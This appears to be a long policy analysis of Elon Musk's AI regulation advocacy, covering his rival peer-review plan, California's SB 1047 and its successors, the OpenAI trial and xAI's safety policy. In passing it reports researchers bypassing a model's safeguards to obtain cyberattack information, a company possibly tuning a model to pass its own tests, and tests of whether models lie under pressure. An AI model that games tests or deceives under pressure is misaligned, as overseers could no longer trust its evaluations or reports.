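Musk's 2026 plan was stronger than his 2023 plan in one way, because a government could block a model at the end of the process. Its two-week review was also short. At the growth rates he had given Sunak, AI would become 6 to 9 percent more capable in that time, compared with 14 to 21 percent during Hassabis's 30 days. But the referee would no longer be independent. By then Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all supported outside testing and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Musk had called for an agency long before any of them publicly campaigned for one on behalf of a leading lab, but of the four, he now proposed the smallest role for government.

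His reason, he told Minton Beddoes, was that someone in government without deep technical understanding would find it hard to know whether a model should be released, while competitors would know and would have every incentive to speak up. He was too pessimistic about government. Britain's institute had been testing frontier models for more than two years, and two of the three experts who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations about Hassabis's plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, had advised on AI inside American agencies. His argument about competitors is better, and their knowledge and incentive to speak up are what most distinguish them from an ordinary referee.

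### What changes when the referee is a competitor

Several rivals will probably find more faults than one inspector. For illustration, suppose four rivals each independently have a 30 percent chance of finding a particular dangerous fault. The chance that all four miss it is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 76 percent. Musk made this argument without numbers at the All-In Summit in September. He compared testing to proofreading, because authors overlook their own mistakes, and warned that a company might tune a model to pass its own tests without making it safer. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, published an abridged transcript.

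The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each rival wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, the chance that a safe model gets past all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent. About a third of safe models would then face at least one unfounded objection, and rivals who profit from a delay might object more often. Neither the developer nor its rivals can decide which objections are sound, so the decision falls to the government officials whose judgement Musk wanted to avoid relying on.

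Musk's own example, Anthropic's model Fable 5, shows the problem. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and two days later Amazon warned the White House that its researchers had got around the safeguards and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Friday night the government had barred foreigners from using Fable and the model underneath it, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. Musk told Minton Beddoes that Amazon, rather than any official, had discovered the danger, and that the government stepped in when the developer did not act, "which is literally what just occurred".

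He was right that officials had missed it. Anthropic had told them several times that the release was coming, and they had not objected. But it is unclear whether they were right to act when they did. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had argued the bypass was narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Officials had about a day to settle a technical argument between companies, which Musk says they are bad at doing.

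Amazon was also an unusual rival because it makes its own AI models but is a major investor in Anthropic. Its warning went against its own financial interest, which made it easier to believe. A warning from xAI about OpenAI would not have that advantage. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. If so, this was closer to an official consulting an expert than to competitors policing one another.

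Rivals also have little reason to report a fault that their own models share. Anthropic partly defended itself by saying that other models could do the same things as Fable. If that was true, a competitor that reported Fable would have been inviting officials to examine its own products. An independent inspector would not have that worry. The faults that every company shares may also be the most dangerous, because customers can't avoid them by switching.

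The plan has practical problems too:

- A rival could use the test to learn a competitor's plans, or train its own model on the answers. At the All-In Summit Musk suggested auditing the logs of each test to catch this, which would work better against wholesale copying than against learning from what one has seen.
- Chinese labs would get early access to models that the US government might consider too dangerous to share. Under June's order, letting them test Fable would have been illegal.
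- Regular calls between competitors about whether to delay one another's products could break antitrust law, unless the government gave them an exemption or took part.
- Musk wanted reviews for models "far more intelligent" than anything that already existed. A company that was behind, as xAI was, would often escape review while getting an early look at the leaders' work.

Musk's favourite precedent was the American film industry, which gives its own films age ratings and adopted the system largely to keep government censors away. He told Minton Beddoes that it seemed to work quite well. But a board of parents rates the films, not rival studios. The industry's trade association pays the parents, who must have no other connection with the film business. This makes the system closer to Hassabis's standards body than to Musk's plan. Mistakes in rating films also do far less harm than wrongly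 approving an AI.

Peer review is still useful, because a week of testing by competitors is better than no outside testing and companies could begin it without waiting for Congress. Musk did not present it as the final arrangement, and said in September that more regulation might be needed over time, perhaps including a regulator set up by Congress. Peer review would work best as evidence for an independent body with staff able to judge it, which is roughly the referee he had asked for at Bletchley.

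Musk could have started with his own company, xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model. xAI published one the following month. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats but do not share unreleased models. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he had proposed his plan to the other companies, Musk said he had suggested it to Hassabis and would probably talk to Amodei. By September Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body of their own, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

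## August 2024: the endorsement of California's SB 1047

"I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill," Musk wrote on X on 26 August 2024. The bill included means of enforcement, though he had told Sunak in November 2023 that an AI referee could do a lot of good without any. He called his endorsement "a tough call" that would upset some people, and added, "For over 20 years, I have been an advocate for AI regulation". Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* has the full wording, in which he compares AI to any other product or technology that might endanger the public.

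Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February, and the California Assembly was about to vote on it. Musk had spent ten years asking for agencies, committees and referees without giving much detail. This was the only time he publicly backed a specific bill, so its text is the best evidence of what regulation he would accept.

### What the bill required

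SB 1047 applied only to the largest models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, using computing that would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

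The developer's main duty was to take "reasonable care" to prevent a "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
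- other harms of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The harms it did count can all fall far short of existential risk, so a legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might end civilisation. But the third kind of harm also covers the scenario Musk described to the governors in 2017, in which an AI starts a war to raise the value of a share portfolio.

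Before training a covered model, a company had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The company judged this itself and did not need anyone's permission.

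The state attorney general could have sued a company that violated the bill. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, punitive damages or a court order, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Michigan Public (2024) described the bill as making companies liable for harms caused by AI models, which is too broad, because the state would have had to show that the company broke one of its duties.

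The bill also protected whistleblowers. A company could not stop its employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from taking concerns about critical harm to the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. The company also had to give them an anonymous way to complain internally and send each person who used it a monthly update.

Of the five kinds of regulation, SB 1047 was mainly a set of duties backed by liability, with some information-gathering and yearly outside audits. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed the rules, but would not have tested its models themselves. The bill also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have approved regulations and guidance but had no power over particular models, so it was nothing like the FAA. It would have started work in January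 2026, a year after companies' main duties began. The bill Musk endorsed therefore reversed the order he usually recommended, in which government learns about AI before regulating it.

### Would it have covered Grok?

xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, two weeks before Musk's post. It was almost certainly too small. Musk had said in April that training it took about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations a second each, and the same 40 percent efficiency as in the GPT-4 calculation, they would have needed 12.5 million seconds, or almost five months without a break, to reach 10^26.

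Its successor, Grok 3, would have qualified. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) noted that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Musk said it had 100,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, using about 69.6 million hours of chip time. At $2.50 an hour, a fairly low cloud price for 2024, the training would cost about $174 million, well above the bill's second threshold. The price would have had to fall below about $1.44 an hour for a model of that size to fall under that threshold.

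Outside estimates agree. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

For a model like these, xAI would have had the following duties.

| When | What xAI would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol, leaving out trade secrets |
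| Before release | Test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
| Within 30 days of release | Send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or somebody more senior |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| Every year | Review the protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish the report |

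Grok 3 would have avoided SB 1047's duties before training by a few weeks or months, because xAI had almost finished the main training by 1 January 2025, when the law would have taken effect. The duties before release would have applied, since the model came out in February. Grok 4, which xAI released without the usual safety report, would have been subject to both sets of duties. xAI would have needed a published protocol before it started training the model and detailed test records before releasing it.

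Most of this was paperwork and testing that xAI could easily afford. The civil penalties were also modest for a company that had raised $6 billion that May. For a model that cost $174 million to train, they would have been at most about $17 million for a first violation and $52 million for a later one. Damages were a greater threat because the bill did not cap them. A Florida jury later awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla over a single crash.

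Musk acknowledged in a second post that the bill would affect his own company. "The xAI team is primarily in Palo Alto, so this affects us too," he wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). The bill would have affected xAI, but his reason was wrong, because it applied to any developer of a covered model that did business in California, wherever its staff worked. Moving to Texas would not have exempted xAI or OpenAI. The fact that the bill covered xAI on the same terms as its rivals also weakens the suspicion that he meant to burden them.

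### "A tough call"

Musk did not explain why the decision was difficult or which parts of the bill he liked. In his second post, he called his support a "bitter pill".

The endorsement put Musk at odds with one of his own investors. Marc Andreessen was among the bill's best-known opponents, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had put money into both xAI and Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk also had no reason to do a favour for Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill. The two had clashed that summer over a California law that stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a change in a child's gender identity. Musk cited that law when he announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas.

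The endorsement probably hurt Musk more than his earlier calls for regulation, which had named no bill and offended few people he depended on. But he gave it only two days before the Assembly voted, and Wiener had finished his main amendments by mid-August. There is no sign that Musk tried to shape the text or lobbied the governor to sign it. Anthropic, by contrast, had sent detailed letters over the summer and got much of what it asked for.

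### "For over 20 years"

No public statement by Musk about AI regulation is known from August 2004, twenty years before the post. He has said that as a student he thought AI would be one of the things that most affected humanity, which shows an interest in AI but not advocacy for regulating it. Isaacson traces Musk's fear of AI to his 2012 conversation with Hassabis.

Musk's earliest known public warning about AI was in a CNBC interview in June 2014, and his earliest known call for regulation was at MIT that October. He had therefore publicly advocated AI regulation for just under ten years when he wrote the post. In December 2022 he had claimed "over a decade", ten years less than he claimed in the post 20 months later.

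Musk repeated the figure in his second post, writing that he was "just being consistent with what I've been saying for 20 years", so it was not a typing error. Hetzner and Business Insider both printed it without comment. He may have been counting private conversations, but nobody can check those. The exaggeration does little to weaken his point, since ten years is a long time to have argued for something and the bill fit most of what he had argued, but it is a reason to check other dates and numbers he gives from memory.

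### The case against the bill

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed SB 1047, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). So did three California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, as Intelligize's *Consensus Yet to Form on California’s Approach to AI Regulation* reported.

OpenAI and Google both warned that separate state rules would fragment regulation. Fifty different safety laws would be a nuisance, and a state has no power to negotiate with China. Wiener agreed that regulating AI was a job for Congress, but told Bloomberg that Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology, so California should lead. He has been right about Congress so far. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI had openly called for licensing of the most powerful models. A licence is a heavier burden than anything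 in SB 1047, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill is consistent with that call only if it wanted strict federal rules and was content to have none until they arrived.

Yann LeCun of Meta wrote in July that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI", while recommending an argument by Andrew Ng, who had led Google's first large deep-learning project. Meta's models were open in the sense that anyone could download and alter them.

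"Kill" was an exaggeration, because the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, explained that a company could release any covered model openly after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. But the protocol had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, so Meta would have had to judge how dangerous a model might become after a stranger altered it. That is easy for a weak model but very difficult for a strong one. The bill's supporters could answer that a model shouldn't be available for anyone to download if removing its safeguards turns it into a weapon. The two sides disagreed about whether such models were coming soon.

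**Regulating uses instead of models.** Andreessen's firm wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI, not those who develop it. Ng made a similar argument using the electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb. Nobody expects the manufacturer to guarantee that the motor will never end up in a bomb.

This argument works well for most uses of AI. A hospital and a toy company may use the same model, and the hospital should follow stricter rules. The argument works less well for critical harms. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law and will not obey a rule about using chatbots, but the developer can test beforehand whether the model could help make one. A motor also contributes very little to a bomb, and the bill accounted for this by excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

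Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed, and wanted rules that would help small entrepreneurs and academics instead of letting big technology companies dominate. Since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, almost no start-up would have had direct duties. The indirect effect is a more serious worry, because many small companies build their products on free models from Meta and would have suffered if the bill had made Meta stop releasing its best ones.

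Lofgren, like the critics of the pause letter, thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and misinformation.

### The case for the bill

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, supported the bill. He thought it balanced AI's benefits and dangers sensibly, and that the dangers required a strongly enforceable law. Yoshua Bengio was also a vocal supporter. Both men shared Musk's worry about losing control of AI, so they did not think a company's promise to be careful was enough.

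Wiener called it a "light-touch bill", according to Hetzner, and his supporters argued that many leading companies had already promised to do most of what it required. If so, the law would have required little more of them and mainly affected companies that broke their promises. The companies' best argument for opposing it anyway is that a mandatory test that misses something may lead to a lawsuit, while the same failure in a voluntary test is an embarrassment.

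Anthropic moved from criticism to cautious support. In the week before Musk's post, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". By then Wiener had accepted several changes Anthropic had proposed. An earlier version would have let the attorney general seek penalties for careless safety practices before any harm occurred. The final version reserved the largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

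The amendments made the bill more reactive, but most of it remained proactive because the protocol, the tests and the shutdown requirement still applied before any harm occurred. Musk did not say whether he preferred the earlier version.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly, so Musk's post could have decided the result there only if it had won over at least eight members in two days.

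The bill had strong support in the Senate before Musk endorsed it. A Senate committee approved it by 5 votes to 0 on 16 May, with both Republicans not voting, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), and the full Senate passed it five days later by 32 to 1. After his endorsement, 30 senators supported it and 9 opposed it. Nothing in these figures suggests that his post helped, but the loss of support does not mean that it backfired, because technology companies and members of Congress had campaigned against the bill all summer.

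Intelligize wrote that week that it was hard to tell whether Musk's support would make the bill more or less popular. He was an awkward ally in Sacramento, where Democrats controlled both chambers, because he had endorsed Donald Trump in July and was moving his companies' headquarters out of the state. No legislator is known to have credited him with changing their mind. Governor Newsom, whose decision mattered most, vetoed the bill.

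### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted the argument for proactive regulation but objected to how the bill chose its targets. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

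His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Taken alone, this is a reason to extend the bill to more models rather than leave the largest ones without rules. That would have been difficult under the bill's design, because the state agency could have lowered the minimum number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost minimum.

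Later events partly support him. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that reportedly cost about $6 million, though CSIS notes that the full development cost was probably much higher. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software flaws without human help. Mythos was not among the three models that Epoch listed above 10^26 operations the following month, though Epoch may have lacked the data for an estimate. The threshold covers Grok 3 but may miss Mythos, so it is not a very good measure of danger.

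Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not a company used it in a high-risk setting. This criticism is weaker here than it would be against a law on biased hiring software, where it would be fair because the setting determines the harm. A terrorist could seek help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot, so the developer of a powerful model would have to test it even if people mostly used it for routine tasks.

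Newsom also wrote that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. More evidence would certainly have helped, but AI companies held much of it. SB 1047 would have given the state incident reports, audit reports and access to safety protocols, and the veto left officials to look for evidence without them.

The economic argument was less prominent in Newsom's veto message. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and warned against curtailing innovation. He did not mention Musk. The Los Angeles Times noted the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

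The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. California's legislators had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

### SB 53 in California

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to study frontier models and recommend policies. Their report came out in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow much of it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the new law as building on the report.

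This came fairly close to the insight before oversight that Musk had wanted since 2017, though the experts had no legal right to look inside AI companies.

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. Wiener dropped the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo a yearly audit, along with the duties for companies that rent out computing clusters. He also dropped the liability for harm, one of the most controversial parts of the earlier bill, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted while SB 53 was still in the legislature.

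SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which is probably the biggest change. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's safety protocol too weak, partly by comparing it with those of its competitors. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own plan, but a company that publishes an unambitious plan and follows it faces little risk of a fine.

SB 53 also fails to cover cheap but dangerous models, the problem with SB 1047 that Newsom had emphasised in his veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers above the threshold have a lighter reporting duty, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Newsom seems to have been more comfortable with a narrow law that required less.

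### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its first version was closer to SB 1047, because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one that was almost word for word SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes along those lines.

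Illinois brought back the outside audit with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers will need a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires.

| Provision of SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
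|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | No | No | No |
| Duties for operators of computing clusters | No | No | No |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The table's Illinois information comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), which describes the signed law. CSIS, whose analysis stops in June 2026, gives the ordinary deadline in Illinois as 15 days.

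Dunne (2026) argues in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three states appear to have coordinated, since their laws share definitions and core duties and each adds something to the others. He expects many companies to follow the strictest of the three everywhere, because that is simpler than running a different safety programme for each state. If he is right, the Illinois audit will matter well beyond Illinois. The three laws revive much of the public disclosure that SB 1047 would have required of AI companies, but little of the power it would have given courts over them.

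### Musk's silence on the later laws

As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had recorded no public position by xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act, or federal attempts to override state AI laws. Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a position on SB 315 since then.

His silence on SB 53 is the most surprising. The bill had the same author as SB 1047, dealt with the same dangers and asked less of companies, so anyone who had supported SB 1047 should have found it easier to support. It also affected his company xAI. Using Epoch's estimates, CSIS calculated that SB 53 would in practice cover the models of only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. He may have thought the new law too weak to bother with, or had other priorities by then, but he has not explained his silence.

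Other companies did endorse later state AI bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, citing the lessons of SB 1047, and wrote that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because of the outside evaluations, but in 2026 it joined Anthropic in endorsing the Illinois bill that made outside audits compulsory (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor Pritzker signed that bill less than three weeks before The Economist published Musk's proposal for rival companies to review one another's models.

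## Did self-interest drive the advocacy?

Musk's silence on SB 53 is what one would expect if he favoured AI regulation only while it restrained his competitors, so commercial advantage is one possible explanation of his advocacy. A simpler one is that AI frightened him and he wanted governments to act. He may also have feared AI mainly in other people's hands and trusted only himself to build it safely.

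His motives may have been mixed, and they may have changed, but these explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What Musk should have done | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Warned people privately as well as publicly, backed rules that bound his own companies, and run xAI carefully | Careless safety work at xAI, or silence when he had a good chance of being heard |
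| Commercial advantage | Asked for rules when he was behind, and for rules that fell mainly on rivals | Calls for regulation that could bring him nothing or might cost him money |
| Fear of AI in other people's hands | Warned people sincerely, built AI himself and insisted on controlling it | Support for an outsider with the power to stop his own company |

Musk's fear of AI controlled by other people fits the whole record best, although commercial interest explains more of what xAI has done since 2025. Fear is also the easiest explanation to defend unfairly, because almost anything a worried owner of an AI company does can look like evidence for it.

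### Calls that could not have helped him

When Musk asked for oversight at MIT in 2014, he had no AI company of his own and little to gain from slowing DeepMind. Its owner, Google, was also working on self-driving cars, but a rule broad enough to delay Google's cars would have delayed Tesla's too. Musk was also giving the same warning privately, in the email to Edge's founder that he did not mean for publication.

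In April 2026, Musk repeated his warnings about AI under oath. He told the jury in his suit against OpenAI that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026). Axios reported that he also said he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it a "buzzkill". Because he was trying to win a lawsuit, this testimony adds little to what he wrote in 2014, when he had no lawsuit and no rival product.

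He also backed rules that would have bound his own companies. His 2020 post naming Tesla had no practical consequences for him, but SB 1047 would have exposed xAI to yearly audits and uncapped damages. His support for the bill is hard to explain by commercial self-interest, because it put the same duties on xAI as on Google, which had far more money and staff to meet them.

### "The paladin of safety and regulation"

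Most of the evidence against Musk's sincerity comes from his own lawsuit against OpenAI. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and OpenAI answered that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, therefore had good reason to attack Musk's record on safety. According to Axios, Savitt challenged Musk's portrayal of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation".

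Less than two years after he endorsed SB 1047 in a post, Musk asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation. His question is evidence only that he had a poor memory for his own posts.

Savitt then asked whether Musk had raised the subject with President Trump. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) noted that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, was an old colleague of Musk's from PayPal, but they recorded no answer from Musk. In the first months of 2025, Musk led an effort for Trump to cut federal spending and was often at the White House. There is no public sign that he used this access to ask for an AI regulator. He may have tried privately, or thought it hopeless because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But Musk said he had pressed Obama on AI, so his apparent silence with Trump is evidence against the view that fear of AI alone drove his advocacy.

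Savitt also asked about profit. Musk had told his own lawyer that the people building very advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", Axios reported. Under cross-examination, he agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to build such AI, Musk said he had already formed one, OpenAI, and asked, "Why would I create another one?" The local news site Piedmont Exedra considered this his best moment, but the answer did not explain why he chose a for-profit structure for xAI. The company began as a public benefit corporation, a business that commits itself to a public purpose alongside profit, and dropped that status in 2024.

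At the OpenAI trial, Savitt asked Musk if he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (Ars Technica, 2026) counted this against him because xAI also issues such documents. But "safety card" is an informal name for what OpenAI calls a system card and xAI calls a model card, so he may not have recognised the term.

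Savitt's broadest suggestion was that Musk became more concerned whenever somebody else was in charge. The table compares this suggestion with the main periods of Musk's advocacy.

| Period | Who was ahead in AI | What Musk asked for | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google and DeepMind | Some regulatory oversight | Yes |
| 2017 | DeepMind, while Musk co-chaired OpenAI | Regulators who could make companies wait | Partly |
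| 2018 to 2022 | Google and OpenAI | An agency, in shorter and vaguer terms | No |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | A pause | Yes |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI catching up | SB 1047 | Partly |
| 2025 | Several companies, with xAI close to the front | No known call for a particular law | Yes |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Review of new models by rivals | Yes |

The suggestion that Musk's concern sharpened when competitors were ahead fits the record fairly well, but a competitor was ahead for nearly the whole period, so his concern could hardly have sharpened at any other time. The best test is 2025, when Grok 4 led some independent rankings on its release in July and Musk did not comment on SB 53 before it became law. His silence fits the suggestion, but one quiet year is weak evidence, particularly as he spent much of it working for Trump and then quarrelling with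 him.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept much of this subject out of the trial. She barred discussion of extinction and, according to Lopatto and Robertson, did not let the lawyers address the safety of particular products. She allowed only a limited line of questions, so Ars Technica's report that Musk had lost a fight to keep out xAI's safety record is only partly right. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", Piedmont Exedra reported. This is ironic but not necessarily hypocritical, since someone who thinks that others will build a dangerous machine anyway may sincerely decide to build it first, as Altman had proposed to Musk in 2015.

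### Who should control OpenAI

Altman's testimony on 12 May gave the strongest support to the idea that Musk trusted only himself. In 2017, the founders were planning a for-profit company to pay for more computing power. Altman said that Musk at first wanted "total control" of it and suggested that he should have 90 percent of the equity, and that he later asked for less, but always for a majority. Altman said he was "extremely uncomfortable" with this because OpenAI's founders had thought that no one person should control very powerful AI, however good their intentions.

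Altman recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that perhaps it should pass to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported this as something Musk wanted, which is stronger than the careless answer Altman described. But even Altman's account suggests that the concentration of power over AI was not Musk's main fear, because someone who mainly feared it would have thought about who would take control next.

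Musk did not deny asking for control of OpenAI, but said that later shareholders would have diluted it. Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) reports that he at first wanted four of the seven board seats and compared the plan with Tesla, where his stake had fallen to around 15 percent. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's claim that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control. If so, Musk's assurance about dilution meant little. SpaceX is also a less reassuring precedent than Tesla, because Musk kept voting control when it went public.

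Other witnesses described what Musk said when he left OpenAI in February 2018. Josh Achiam, a researcher there, testified that Musk seemed to want to "race" to build general AI because he feared what somebody else would do with it. When Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was reckless, Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most, and that safety work had no purpose "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not".

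Both witnesses had large stakes in OpenAI, Achiam's worth more than $50 million and Brockman's perhaps $30 billion, and they were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier. But their accounts agree, and the reasoning they describe is close to what Musk had told the governors in Providence seven months before the meeting, that a careful company that falls behind protects nobody. He had concluded in Providence that regulators must restrain everyone, and at OpenAI that he must win. He seems to have wanted both, since three weeks after the meeting he was in Austin, calling the lack of oversight "insane".

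### What the jury decided

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the case in 2024, and the law gave him two to three years to bring his claims. The jury's finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal.

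The verdict in Musk's suit against OpenAI does not show whether he was sincere. Jurors had to decide when his claims arose, not why he brought them. They did not even rule on his main complaint, that OpenAI had broken its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The issue closest to his motives was OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which lets a court turn away a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same affair. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never reached that defence. If they had ruled on it, the public would have learned about his recruiting but very little about his fear of AI.

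### How xAI handled safety

xAI is the best test of what Musk does when he has control. It published a draft safety policy in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and finished it in August. That version covered two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. On questions that might help somebody make a weapon, a model had to give a forbidden answer less than one time in 20 before xAI would release it. For loss of control, the danger Musk had talked about most, the limit was a rate of dishonesty below one in two on a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

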